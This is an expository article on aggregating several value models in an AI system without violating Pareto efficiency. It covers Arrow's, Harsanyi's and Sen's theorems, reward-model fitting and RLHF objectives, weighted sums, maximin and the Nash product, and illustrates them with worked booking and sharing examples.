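# Combining conflicting value models in an AI system without violating Pareto efficiency

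## Value models and what Pareto efficiency requires of them

A value model is a function that scores or ranks options by how good they are for one person, under one hypothesis about values, or according to one principle. An AI system with several value models needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines them into one ranking or choice. Pareto efficiency is a minimal standard for the result. It requires that the system not pick an option if another available option is at least as good according to every model and better according to at least one.

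Although the standard looks hard to violate when stated like that, whether a rule meets it depends on what the models represent and on whether one applies the standard to a ranking, a single choice or a whole course of conduct.

### Where several value models come from

A system may serve several people at once. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider software that a team of office workers controls jointly, a family's household robots, and a security system that several companies or nations share. Each party has its own value model, but the system needs one policy for all of them. A policy is a rule that sets what the system does, or the probability of each action, after each possible history of observations. A chatbot with millions of users can hardly have a separate model for each, since most users supply too little data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in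 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a common compromise in which researchers group the people who supply judgments by demographics or by patterns in their preferences, then fit one model to each group.

Even a system with a single user may hold several value models, because the user's words and actions fit more than one account of what they want. A system may also be uncertain about which moral theory is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give their agents a score function for each of several rival moral theories. A lie that saves a life, for example, might be right under a utilitarian theory but wrong under one that forbids lying. Each theory gets a credence, the probability that it is correct, and the credences add up to one. They assume the credences are fixed in advance, based on the designer's beliefs or a survey.

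Developers can also write down principles and build a value model for each. Williams (2024) did this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* with about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on one principle at a time. Williams trained a separate scoring model on each set of comparisons, then combined the scores into a single number and used it to train small language models. Seven ways of combining the scores, from a weighted sum to taking the lowest score, produced results that differed by no more than noise. Because the models were small and the test prompts ordinary, the finding is little evidence about cases where the principles conflict strongly, which is where the choice of rule should matter.

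### Agreement as a claim and as evidence

The unanimity condition, which economists also call the weak Pareto condition, requires that if every value model ranks a strictly above b, the combined ranking must too. The reason for accepting it depends on what the models represent.

When value models stand for people, the Pareto condition protects their claim to what they all prefer. If everyone whose preferences count prefers a to b, a designer whose system picks b has to explain on whose behalf it does so. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work shaped the modern theory of collective choice, thought the condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) quotes this remark and then reports an objection from another economist, Amartya Sen. When everyone's preferences agree,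 the condition lets those preferences alone decide, regardless of the motives behind them or the effects on rights or equality. Sen objected on moral grounds to giving preferences even this much power. He also showed that the condition can conflict with protected choices, in which a person decides between options that differ only in their own private affairs.

Agreement among hypotheses matters because it is evidence about which option is better, not because overruling a hypothesis would wrong it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, make the same distinction for elections. On one view, voters' preferences are simply their own, and voting is a way to reach a compromise among them. On the other, some candidates really are better than others, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these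 views "subjective" and "objective" social choice.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the models' errors arise. Suppose that a and b are equally likely at the outset to be the better option, and that each of ten models ranks them correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If all ten rank a first, the odds that a is better are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the ten are copies of one model, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Conitzer and Sandholm go further and prove that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule, including those that go against a unanimous vote, is the best estimate of the truth under some pattern of errors.

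If the correct hypothesis is certain to be on the system's list, an option that is better under every hypothesis on the list must actually be better. Few designers could guarantee that, though, and without the guarantee, agreement among the hypotheses is at most good evidence that the option is better.

Written principles raise a similar worry, because the list may be incomplete. One response may beat another on factuality, politeness and conciseness and still disclose a secret that no principle covers, so agreement among the principles is only as trustworthy as the list itself.

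Developers often blur the line between claims and evidence. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard way of training language models on human judgments treats the judges as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That may be harmless when judges disagree through carelessness, but when they want different things, the training still settles the dispute by a rule nobody has stated.

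### Rankings, scores and dominance

Some value models only rank options. A ranking, in the form Arrow used, compares every pair of options, allows ties, and is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Other value models assign options numerical scores that also show how much better one option is than another. These differences matter when evaluating lotteries, which give each of several options a stated probability. A numerical model values a lottery by its expected score, the average of the options' scores weighted by their probabilities.

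For example, two people might share an assistant that must book one evening out for them both. Model 1 scores the options for the first person, and model 2 scores them for the second.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Does another sure option dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | no |
| Q | 0 | 10 | no |
| R | 4 | 4 | no |
| S | 3 | 3 | yes, R does |

Model 1 ranks P above R and R above S, but that ranking alone doesn't determine whether the first person would prefer R for certain or a coin toss between P and S. The scores imply a preference for the toss, because its expected score is 6.5 and R's score is 4.

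An option is Pareto-dominated when another available option is at least as good on every value model and better on at least one. R scores higher than S on both models, so R dominates S. Among P, Q and R, every switch makes somebody worse off. The second person loses four points in a move from R to P, the first person loses four in a move from R to Q, and one of them loses all ten in a move between P and Q. These three options are Pareto-efficient, meaning no available option dominates them, and together they form the efficient set, or Pareto frontier. R belongs to this set only if the assistant must pick a sure option, because a lottery over P and Q can dominate it.

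An efficient option does not necessarily improve on every inefficient one. P is efficient and S is not, but switching from S to P takes three points from the second person. Only switching from S to R hurts nobody.

Efficiency does not determine which of P, Q and R to book. An evening that gives one person everything and the other nothing is efficient, and so is an equal compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman find the same limitation in multi-objective reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training agents on several goals at once. These methods aim to find the set of efficient trade-offs, but someone still has to decide which one to deploy.

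Testing for dominance requires only the rankings. If model 1 measured in units a hundred times smaller, P would score 1,000 instead of 10, but R would still dominate S and nothing else. Choosing within the efficient set generally takes more information, as Arrow's theorem shows. For three or more options, no aggregation rule can turn every conceivable set of rankings into one combined ranking while satisfying the unanimity condition, avoiding copying a single dictator's strict preferences, and ordering each pair of options only by how the models rank that pair. Sen found that using numerical scores does not avoid this problem unless different people's scores can be compared, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The philosopher Susan Hurley doubted that the theorem applies to moral principles, because a principle, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way, so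 a rule for combining principles doesn't need to handle every conceivable set of rankings.

### Weak and strong forms of the condition

The two common forms of the Pareto condition differ in how they handle ties. The score that model i gives to option a is uᵢ(a).

Weak form: if uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b) for every i, the combined ranking puts a above b.

The strong form of Pareto efficiency requires the combined ranking to put a above b if uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(b) for every i and uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b) for at least one i.

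If we add an option T with scores (3, 8) to the table, T ties with S by model 1 and is better by model 2. The strong form requires T to rank above S, while the weak form leaves their order open. Economists make a parallel distinction for options, calling one weakly efficient if no other is strictly better by every model. If R were unavailable, S would be weakly efficient even though T dominates it. The two forms nearly coincide for models that output long decimal numbers, because these rarely produce exact ties, but they differ more for models that give one to five stars, which often do.

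Some of the rules Williams tested show the difference. Scoring each option by its lowest score satisfies the weak form: if every model rates a above b, then a's lowest score is above b's. But this rule violates the strong form, because S and T both get 3. Another rule takes the average score and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, to penalize disagreement between the models. This rule can fail even the weak form. With λ = ½, an option with scores (4, 10) gets 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so it loses to S, which has scores (3, 3) and gets 3, even though both models prefer it to S. Penalizing disagreement makes some sense when the models are noisy estimates of a single quantity, but much less when they represent two people, one of whom would gain one point and the other seven.

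### From pairwise comparisons to a trained policy

Developers of language models usually learn value models from data, and Halpern and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person, the annotator, marks the better one. From many such marks developers fit a reward model r, a function that gives each response to a prompt a number. Bradley–Terry fitting assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

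Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters until the total loss over all recorded comparisons is as small as they can make it. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

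log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))).

A score gap of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 if it is in the right direction and about 3.05 if it is in the wrong one. The reward model uses one set of parameters to score all responses, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen. Sharing parameters can also make a fitted model reverse a unanimous preference, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves for polynomial models and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

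The next step uses the reward model to train the language model itself. A language model is a policy in the sense above: given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to each possible response. Developers train it to earn high rewards while staying close to the policy it started from, π_base. They look for the policy π that maximises

(expected reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of each response after training is proportional to its probability before training times e^(β r(y)).

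### A ranking, a choice and a whole policy

The Pareto condition can apply at three points in such a system. Halpern and colleagues apply it to a ranking of responses. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward model must score the preferred response higher. Ecoffet and Lehman apply it to a single choice, so the agent should not choose action B in a situation where all theories rank action A above it. Critch and Russell apply it to a whole policy, which they judge by the score each person expects from it before the system starts to act. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if any other policy that raises one person's expected score lowers someone else's.

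A rule can choose an efficient option even when its full ranking violates unanimity. Suppose a rule ranks the options in the table P, Q, S, R. This ranking violates unanimity because it places S above R, but the assistant still books P, which is efficient. The violation doesn't affect the choice until P and Q sell out, when the assistant books S instead of R.

A reward model that ranks responses correctly can also lead to a poor policy. Let R and S now be two possible responses, with rewards of 4 and 3, and suppose the language model initially gives R 10 per cent of the time and S 90 per cent. With β = 1, the trained policy gives R about 23 per cent of the time and S about 77 per cent, so the system still mostly produces the response that both value models rank lower. Each person's expected score is about 3.2, whereas always giving R would bring 4. At β = 5, the share of R rises to about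 94 per cent. A developer could reply that the pull towards the starting policy deliberately guards against errors in the reward model, and that no policy at least as close to the starting policy earns a higher reward. That is correct, so whether the trained policy is Pareto efficient depends on which policies count as available.

Efficient choices can also add up to an inefficient policy. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing the cake's colour. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Whatever the colour, the robot can bring about (30, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 30). None of these dominates another, so an even split is an efficient choice every time. But Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the policy is to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and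 Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Each expects only 20 from always splitting, so that policy is dominated when judged in advance by each person's own beliefs. The advantage lasts only until the robot sees the cake. If it is red, Bob gets nothing, whereas a split would have given him 20.

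## Adding value models with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine numerical value models is to multiply each model's scores by a fixed weight and add the results. With two models, option a gets the combined score w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a), and the system picks the option with the highest total. John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that any rule meeting a few conditions on rationality and unanimity must take this form. The sum only makes sense if a point on one model's scale can be compared with a point on another's. Arrow's theorem is the main reason to make such comparisons instead of using rankings alone.

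### Why rankings are not enough

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can have all five of these properties: it accepts every set of rankings, always returns a ranking, ranks one option above another whenever every model does, lets no single model dictate the result, and orders any two options only by how the models rank those two. Economists call the last property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

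Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that familiar voting rules fail in different ways. Majority voting between pairs can produce a cycle: if three models rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The Borda count avoids cycles by awarding points for position, but it violates independence. Suppose first place among four options earns four points and last place earns one. The rankings ABCD, BACD and BACD then give A 10 points and B 11. If the first model moves B to last place, B drops to 9 and loses to A, although every model still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

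When a rule uses only rankings, independence also excludes information that most people would want it to use. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. On rankings alone, x wins four to one, because rankings don't distinguish losing a toy from losing a life.

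Scores can record that difference, but only if the scales are comparable. In the evening bookings example from the previous section, P scored (10, 0), Q (0, 10), R (4, 4) and S (3, 3), with model 1's score first. With equal weights, P beats R by 10 to 8. If model 2 reported the same preferences in units a tenth of the size, P would still score (10, 0), but R would score (4, 40) and beat P by 44 to 10. If a rule treats the choice of units as meaningless, its result can't depend on that choice, so numerical scores alone don't escape Arrow's theorem.

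The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes how different kinds of comparison across people allow different ways of combining their scores. If gains and losses are comparable, a designer can use weighted sums. If only levels are comparable, so that one can tell who is worse off but not by how much, a designer can still choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Both rules keep Arrow's five properties if independence refers to the scores of x and y instead of their order. Under this weaker condition, two situations with the same individual rankings of x and y can have different combined orders because the sizes of the gains differ.

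### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries over options. It has four assumptions.

1. Each value model judges a lottery by its expected score.
2. The combined ranking also judges lotteries by the expected value of some function U.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
4. If every value model is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined ranking. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

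It follows that U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a) + c for some weights and a constant c. If the combined ranking also satisfies the strong Pareto condition, all the weights can be positive. The third assumption is essential because the theorem fails when people disagree about the facts, as Alice and Bob did about the cake.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag, and later authors supplied several correct ones. The idea behind theirs fits the four bookings. Take a lottery that gives S with probability ½, P with probability ¼ and Q with probability ¼. Model 1 expects ½ × 3 + ¼ × 10 = 4 from it, and so does model 2. Both also give R a score of 4, so by Pareto indifference the combined ranking must tie the lottery with R:

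U(R) = ½U(S) + ¼U(P) + ¼U(Q).

This equation fixes U(S) once the other three combined scores are known. For P, Q and R, the weights have to satisfy

10w₁ + c = U(P), 10w₂ + c = U(Q), 4w₁ + 4w₂ + c = U(R).

These three equations have exactly one solution, whatever the combined scores are. Substituting that solution into the equation for S gives U(S) = 3w₁ + 3w₂ + c, the same weighted sum. With more options and models, the proof sets aside dependent options one at a time, finds weights for the rest, and then shows in the same way that those weights fit the options set aside.

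The strong Pareto condition requires both weights to be positive. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of Q has expected scores of (6, 4), while R has scores of (4, 4). Model 1 prefers the lottery and model 2 is indifferent, so the combined ranking must prefer the lottery. Its combined score exceeds R's by 2w₁, so w₁ must be positive. Swapping the probabilities of P and Q shows that w₂ must be positive too.

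Real systems will rarely meet such conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) relaxes the Pareto condition so that the combined ranking may go against unanimous preferences by a small margin. The combined function is then close to a weighted sum, and gets closer as the margin shrinks. So a developer whose system violates unanimity only slightly is still using something close to fixed weights, even if nobody chose them.

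Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights. As *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out, one can absorb the weights into the value models and write an unweighted sum. Doubling model 1's scores and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units of each model's scores.

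Peitler and Schlag fix the weights by adding further conditions, including one that the rule must not depend on who holds which preferences. Their rule is an unweighted sum of people's scores, where each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. One version uses the best and worst of the options on offer, and another uses the best and worst of every option that could arise in the setting.

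In their market example, the better pricing scheme depends on how the scores are scaled. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everybody $30. Consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price, is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults under separate prices, and $2,500 and $80,000 under the single price. In dollars, the single price gives the larger total, $82,500 compared with $71,250. On the rescaled scores, moving from separate prices to the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33, so separate prices are better if the two groups are equally large. Both methods are weighted sums with positive weights, and both respect unanimity.

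### Which efficient options a weighted sum can reach

Maximizing a weighted sum with strictly positive weights never selects a Pareto-dominated option. If b dominates a, then uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a) is at least zero for every model and positive for at least one. Multiplying these differences by positive weights and adding them gives a positive number, so b has a higher total than a, and a can't be the maximum.

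The argument fails if a weight is zero. Suppose the assistant finds P⁺, a version of P that the second person likes slightly better, with scores (10, 2). With weights (1, 0), P and P⁺ tie at 10, so the assistant may book P even though P⁺ dominates it. Any positive weight on model 2, however small, gives P⁺ the higher total.

Critch and Russell use what they call the Polytope Lemma to answer the converse question of whether every efficient option maximises some weighted sum. They assume that the system may choose a policy by lottery at the start and then follow it. If we plot each policy as a point, with model 1's expected score on the horizontal axis and model 2's on the vertical, the attainable points form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region is convex because lotteries average expected scores.

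If a policy is efficient, no attainable point lies above and to the right of its point. The region of better points is also convex, and a straight line can separate two convex regions that don't overlap. This line passes through the policy's point and can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region of better points. Its equation is therefore w₁x + w₂y = constant, with neither weight negative, and every attainable point lies on or below it. So the efficient policy maximises w₁x + w₂y.

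Critch and Russell state the lemma as an equivalence and allow zero weights, which can admit a dominated option. For example, P maximises the sum with weights (1, 0) but is dominated by P⁺. Requiring strictly positive weights fixes this. With a finite set of options, it also excludes no efficient point, because the region has straight edges and every efficient point on it has a supporting line that slopes strictly downwards.

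In the table of bookings, let w be the weight on model 1 and 1 − w the weight on model 2. P totals 10w and Q totals 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always reaches 5. R totals 4 at every weight, so it never has the highest total, even though no sure option dominates it. This doesn't contradict the lemma, which assumes that lotteries are available. A fair coin toss between P and Q has expected scores of (5, 5) and dominates R, as does any lottery between them that gives P a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If R scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

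The toss is better than R only before the coin lands. Afterwards, one person has 10 and the other has nothing. If the assistant books an evening every week, it can alternate between P and Q and give each person an average of 5 without relying on luck, but it can't alternate when the decision happens only once.

Fixed weights can't single out the even toss either. At w = 0.51 the system always books P, at w = 0.49 it always books Q, and at exactly ½ all lotteries over P and Q are tied. When the frontier is straight or nearly straight, a tiny error in a weight can give everything to one person.

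### Maximin and the Nash product

Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Without lotteries, it picks R, whose lowest score is 4, compared with 3 for S and 0 for P and Q. With lotteries, it picks the fair toss, whose expected score is 5 under each model.

If b dominates a, then b's lowest score is at least as high as a's, so maximin can return a dominated option only when the lowest scores tie. This happens with S and the earlier option T, which scored (3, 8). Leximin, the lexicographic refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. It picks T, and it always satisfies the strong form of the condition.

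With lotteries, the result of maximin also depends on whether the system takes the minimum before or after averaging. If it averages first, the lower of the two expected scores is 5 for the fair toss and 4 for R, so the toss wins. If it first finds the lowest score in each final outcome and then averages, the toss gets 0, because someone always ends up with nothing, and R wins with 4. Both people have a higher expected score under the toss, so taking the minimum first violates the Pareto condition applied to whole policies. Training on the lowest score of each response, one of the methods Williams tried, also takes the minimum first.

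The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It requires a disagreement point d, which gives each person's score if they reach no agreement. Among options that leave nobody below their disagreement score, the rule maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁) × (u₂(a) − d₂).

With d = (0, 0), the products are 0 for P and Q, 16 for R and 9 for S. If lotteries are allowed, the fair toss has the highest product, 5 × 5 = 25. If the first person could instead spend the evening alone at a score of 2, then d = (2, 0). R is still the best sure option, with a product of 2 × 4 = 8, but the best lottery now gives P a probability of 0.6. Its expected scores are (6, 4), and its product is (6 − 2) × 4 = 16. A better outside option therefore gives a person a larger share.

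| Rule | Sure options only | Lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | P or Q, tied | any lottery over P and Q |
| Maximin or leximin on expected scores | R | fair toss, (5, 5) |
| Nash product, d = (0, 0) | R | fair toss, (5, 5) |
| Nash product, d = (2, 0) | R | P with probability 0.6, (6, 4) |

If some option improves on d for everybody, the Nash product selects an efficient option, because raising any score raises the product. If no option does, every product is zero, so the rule ranks a dominated option equally with one that dominates it.

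The rules give different results when one person has more to gain. Suppose Q is worth 20 to the second person instead of 10. The equal-weight sum now selects Q with certainty, for scores of (0, 20). Maximin selects P with probability two thirds, so both people expect about 6.7. The Nash product with d = (0, 0) still selects the fair toss, for expected scores of (5, 10). The change is equivalent to halving the units of model 2, and multiplying one model's scores and its disagreement score by the same number never alters the Nash choice. The rule therefore needs no common scale, but it does need a disagreement point, and it is far from obvious what that would be for two chatbot users who have never met.

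Both of these lotteries also maximise a weighted sum, as the Polytope Lemma requires. The weights are ⅔ and ⅓, compared with ½ and ½ in the original table. In effect, the weights change with the set of options under maximin and the Nash product, but stay fixed under Harsanyi's rule. Changing the weights conflicts with Harsanyi's second assumption. Under both maximin and the Nash product, P and Q tie but a coin toss between them ranks above both, which can't happen if the combined ranking goes by expected value. Peitler and Schlag likewise argue that no ranking that obeys expected-utility theory always puts the Nash solution first.

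The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers (1978) about rules for combining scores that are fully comparable between people. The theorem requires a rule to satisfy the strong Pareto condition, treat people equally, not always favour the best-off person, and not be affected by people who are indifferent between all the options. The only rules that meet these conditions are leximin and rules that agree with the unweighted sum, except perhaps when totals tie.

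### Language models trained on these objectives

Several research groups have applied these rules to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure described in the previous section. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a reward model to each group of annotators and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. It takes the minimum after averaging, so it favours the fair toss over R. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of the links to social choice theory rest on preprints and are not settled practice.

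A reward model trained only on a small group's data has little to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) has the groups share a learned representation, so that data from the majority also help to model the minority. In a sentiment-control test on film reviews, a minority of 1 per cent had a mean score of 0.687 under SharedRep-RLHF, 16.5 per cent higher than under MaxMin-RLHF. As the minority shrank from 20 to 1 per cent, its score fell by 5.5 per cent under SharedRep-RLHF and by 12.3 per cent under MaxMin-RLHF.

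The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were more mixed. SharedRep-RLHF had the higher mean minority score in three of five settings. Its largest gain came with a 5 per cent minority, where it scored 0.288, a little over twice MaxMin-RLHF's score. A maximin objective thus depends on an accurate estimate of the worst-off group's rewards, and that group may well have the least data. Minority scores alone can't establish Pareto efficiency, which also depends on the majority's outcomes.

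*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) measures the loss from pooling everyone's judgments. After standard RLHF, the system agreed with the best-served group's judgments 56.2 per cent of the time and with the worst-served group's 40.3 per cent. Learning separate rewards for each pattern of preferences raised agreement to 68.8 and 73.1 per cent for two minority groups and by 7.3 points for the majority. Every group gained, so the pooled version was Pareto-dominated on this measure. The majority, at about 63.5 per cent, became the worst-served group. Separate rewards work best when the system can answer each group differently, and a single shared answer still requires a rule for combining the rewards.

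Other developers keep fixed weights and change how training uses them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains language models directly on several sets of preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that the user specifies. When an update that improves one objective would worsen another, the method adjusts the update to reduce the conflict. It provably converges to Pareto-critical points, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective. This guarantee is weaker than Pareto efficiency because a large change might still improve them all.

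Nash objectives are rarer. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward for each party from recorded comparisons, then optimised one shared policy for the Nash product, the sum or the minimum. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to assign credit within a response, not to settle conflicts between people.

### Diamond's objection about fairness

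The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the combined ranking obeys expected-utility theory. With equal weights, P, Q and a coin toss between them all have the same total, so Harsanyi's rule ranks booking P and tossing the coin as equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance and P gives them none. The Pareto condition doesn't settle which is better, since the toss gives the first person five fewer points in expectation than P does.

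The philosopher John Broome developed one reply, which is to count unfairness as part of the outcome. Suppose the second person loses a point if the assistant passes them over without a toss. P then scores (10, −1) when the assistant books it without a toss, but (10, 0) when P wins a toss. The toss now has the higher total, and Harsanyi's assumptions still hold. However, the value models must now score how the system reached an option as well as the option itself. Critics add that if any such detail may count as part of an outcome, the expected-utility assumption rules out very little.

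Harsanyi's defenders can also object that a system that strictly prefers a toss to P seems to have a reason to toss again whenever the toss comes up P. The economist Mark Machina answered this with the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets a treat. The parent doesn't toss again when the loser complains, because that child has already had a fair chance. An AI system that follows Diamond's view can likewise avoid endless tossing if its policy takes account of past events, but it must then give up evaluating the remaining options without regard to how they arose.

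### Whether the weights have ethical meaning

Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. Sen replied that the scores in the theorem describe choices between lotteries and need not measure well-being. If someone rates P at 10, R at 6 and Q at 0, they would accept R in place of a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of Q. They may do so because R is 60 per cent as good for them as P, or because they dislike risk.

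Adding scores can lead to a different decision than adding well-being. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their score. An improved R, at (6, 6), has a higher total score than P, at (10, 0), by 12 to 10, but P has the higher total well-being, by 100 to 72. According to Sen, Harsanyi found a formula that reproduces certain rankings but gave no reason to think it adds up people's well-being.

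The economist John Weymark formalized the objection. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he traces it to the claim that expected-utility theory is ordinal. On this view, any order-preserving transformation of the scores represents the same preferences, as long as the formula for valuing lotteries changes to match. Utilitarianism needs more than order because it adds up amounts. Broome and Mathias Risse tried to meet this requirement with the formal theory of measurement. Weymark concedes that they identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but doubts that it gives Harsanyi's conclusion the normative support it needs.

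Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark, who assume that "well-being" already names a definite quantity, which his scores might or might not match. Greaves argues that the term is, or was, indeterminate between several quantities. If so, nobody can ask Harsanyi to prove that his scores match the true one, and he has defended utilitarianism as far as anyone could coherently demand.

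The proof that positive weights select efficient options holds either way, because it uses only the scores. The dispute matters when a developer defends equal weights as showing equal concern for two people. That defence requires a claim about how one person's gains compare with another's, which each person's choices between lotteries can't establish.

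## Why individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences

A weighted sum counts a point the same whatever it is about, so if one person cares strongly enough about what another reads, that concern can outweigh the reader's own wishes. Many people think some personal choices should be protected from this. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of wall colour. If you prefer pink walls to white and everything else is the same, you should have pink, even if most people would like your walls white. Their wish is a meddlesome (or "nosy") preference, meaning a preference about someone else's private affairs.

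Sen's proof that protected choices can conflict with the unanimity condition is surprising, because that condition applies only when nobody disagrees.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen's theorem concerns rules that take everyone's rankings and compare every pair of options. It has three conditions.

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule must handle every logically possible set of rankings.
2. Unanimity: the rule puts x above y if everyone does.
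3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. If a person is decisive over x and y, the rule puts x above y when that person prefers x, and y above x when they prefer y.

No rule that meets all three can guarantee a best option, one that ranks at least as high as every other option available.

Sen's proof uses a story about two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Lewd read it. In Parikh's retelling in *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025), she thinks it worse for someone to enjoy the book than for her to read it in disgust. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

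The three comparisons then go as follows.

- "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads. She decides, so "nobody" goes above "Prude".
- "Nobody reads it" and "Lewd reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads. He decides, so "Lewd" goes above "nobody".
- Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity puts "Prude" above "Lewd".

Each option is now ranked below another, so none is best. The rule therefore fails the first condition, which requires it to work for these rankings.

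The general proof must also cover other pairs of protected choices, and Geist (2009) goes through the cases in lecture slides also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. If two people are decisive over the same pair, they contradict each other as soon as they disagree. If their pairs share one option, the book story gives a cycle. If their pairs share no options, say the first person decides between x and y and the second between z and w. From best to worst, the first ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Then the first person's right puts x above y, unanimity puts y above z, the second person's right puts z above w, and unanimity puts w above x, which completes a cycle.

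### Fewer assumptions than Arrow's theorem

Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't require the combined ranking to be transitive. For example, a rule could violate transitivity by tying x with y and y with z but putting x above z. Sen's theorem allows this because x is still a best option. His proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives either, since it works with a single set of rankings and doesn't depend on what would happen if someone moved a third option.

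A designer might try to avoid the conflict by having the system make choices without a combined ranking. Geist describes a system that picks "nobody" over "Prude", "Lewd" over "nobody" and "Prude" over "Lewd" when it faces only two options, and picks "Prude" when it faces all three. Every choice between two options satisfies the conditions. But Geist calls this cheating, because the conditions don't cover choices among more than two options. Suppose they are extended to forbid choosing any option that a right or a unanimous preference ranks below another available option. Then the system can't choose anything when all three options are available, as they normally would be.

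### A shared assistant

Suppose A and B share an assistant that can show an unfiltered answer to A, to B or to nobody. A has Prude's preferences and B has Lewd's.

| Option | A's score | B's score | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A sees it | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| B sees it | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The equal-weight sum picks "A sees it", even though A prefers "nobody sees it" and the choice between those two options is A's. If the assistant respects both protected choices, A's preference rules out "A sees it" and B's rules out "nobody sees it", so the assistant shows the answer to B. That scores 0 for A and 5 for B. Both would score five points higher with "A sees it".

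Changing the weights doesn't help. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the totals are 10w for "nobody", 10 − 5w for "A sees it" and 5 − 5w for "B sees it". "B sees it" never wins because it always scores five points less than "A sees it". The highest total goes to "A sees it" when w is below ⅔, which overrides A, and to "nobody" when w is above ⅔, which overrides B. Those two options tie at exactly ⅔. Without lotteries, maximin and the Nash product with a disagreement point of (0, 0) also pick "A sees it".

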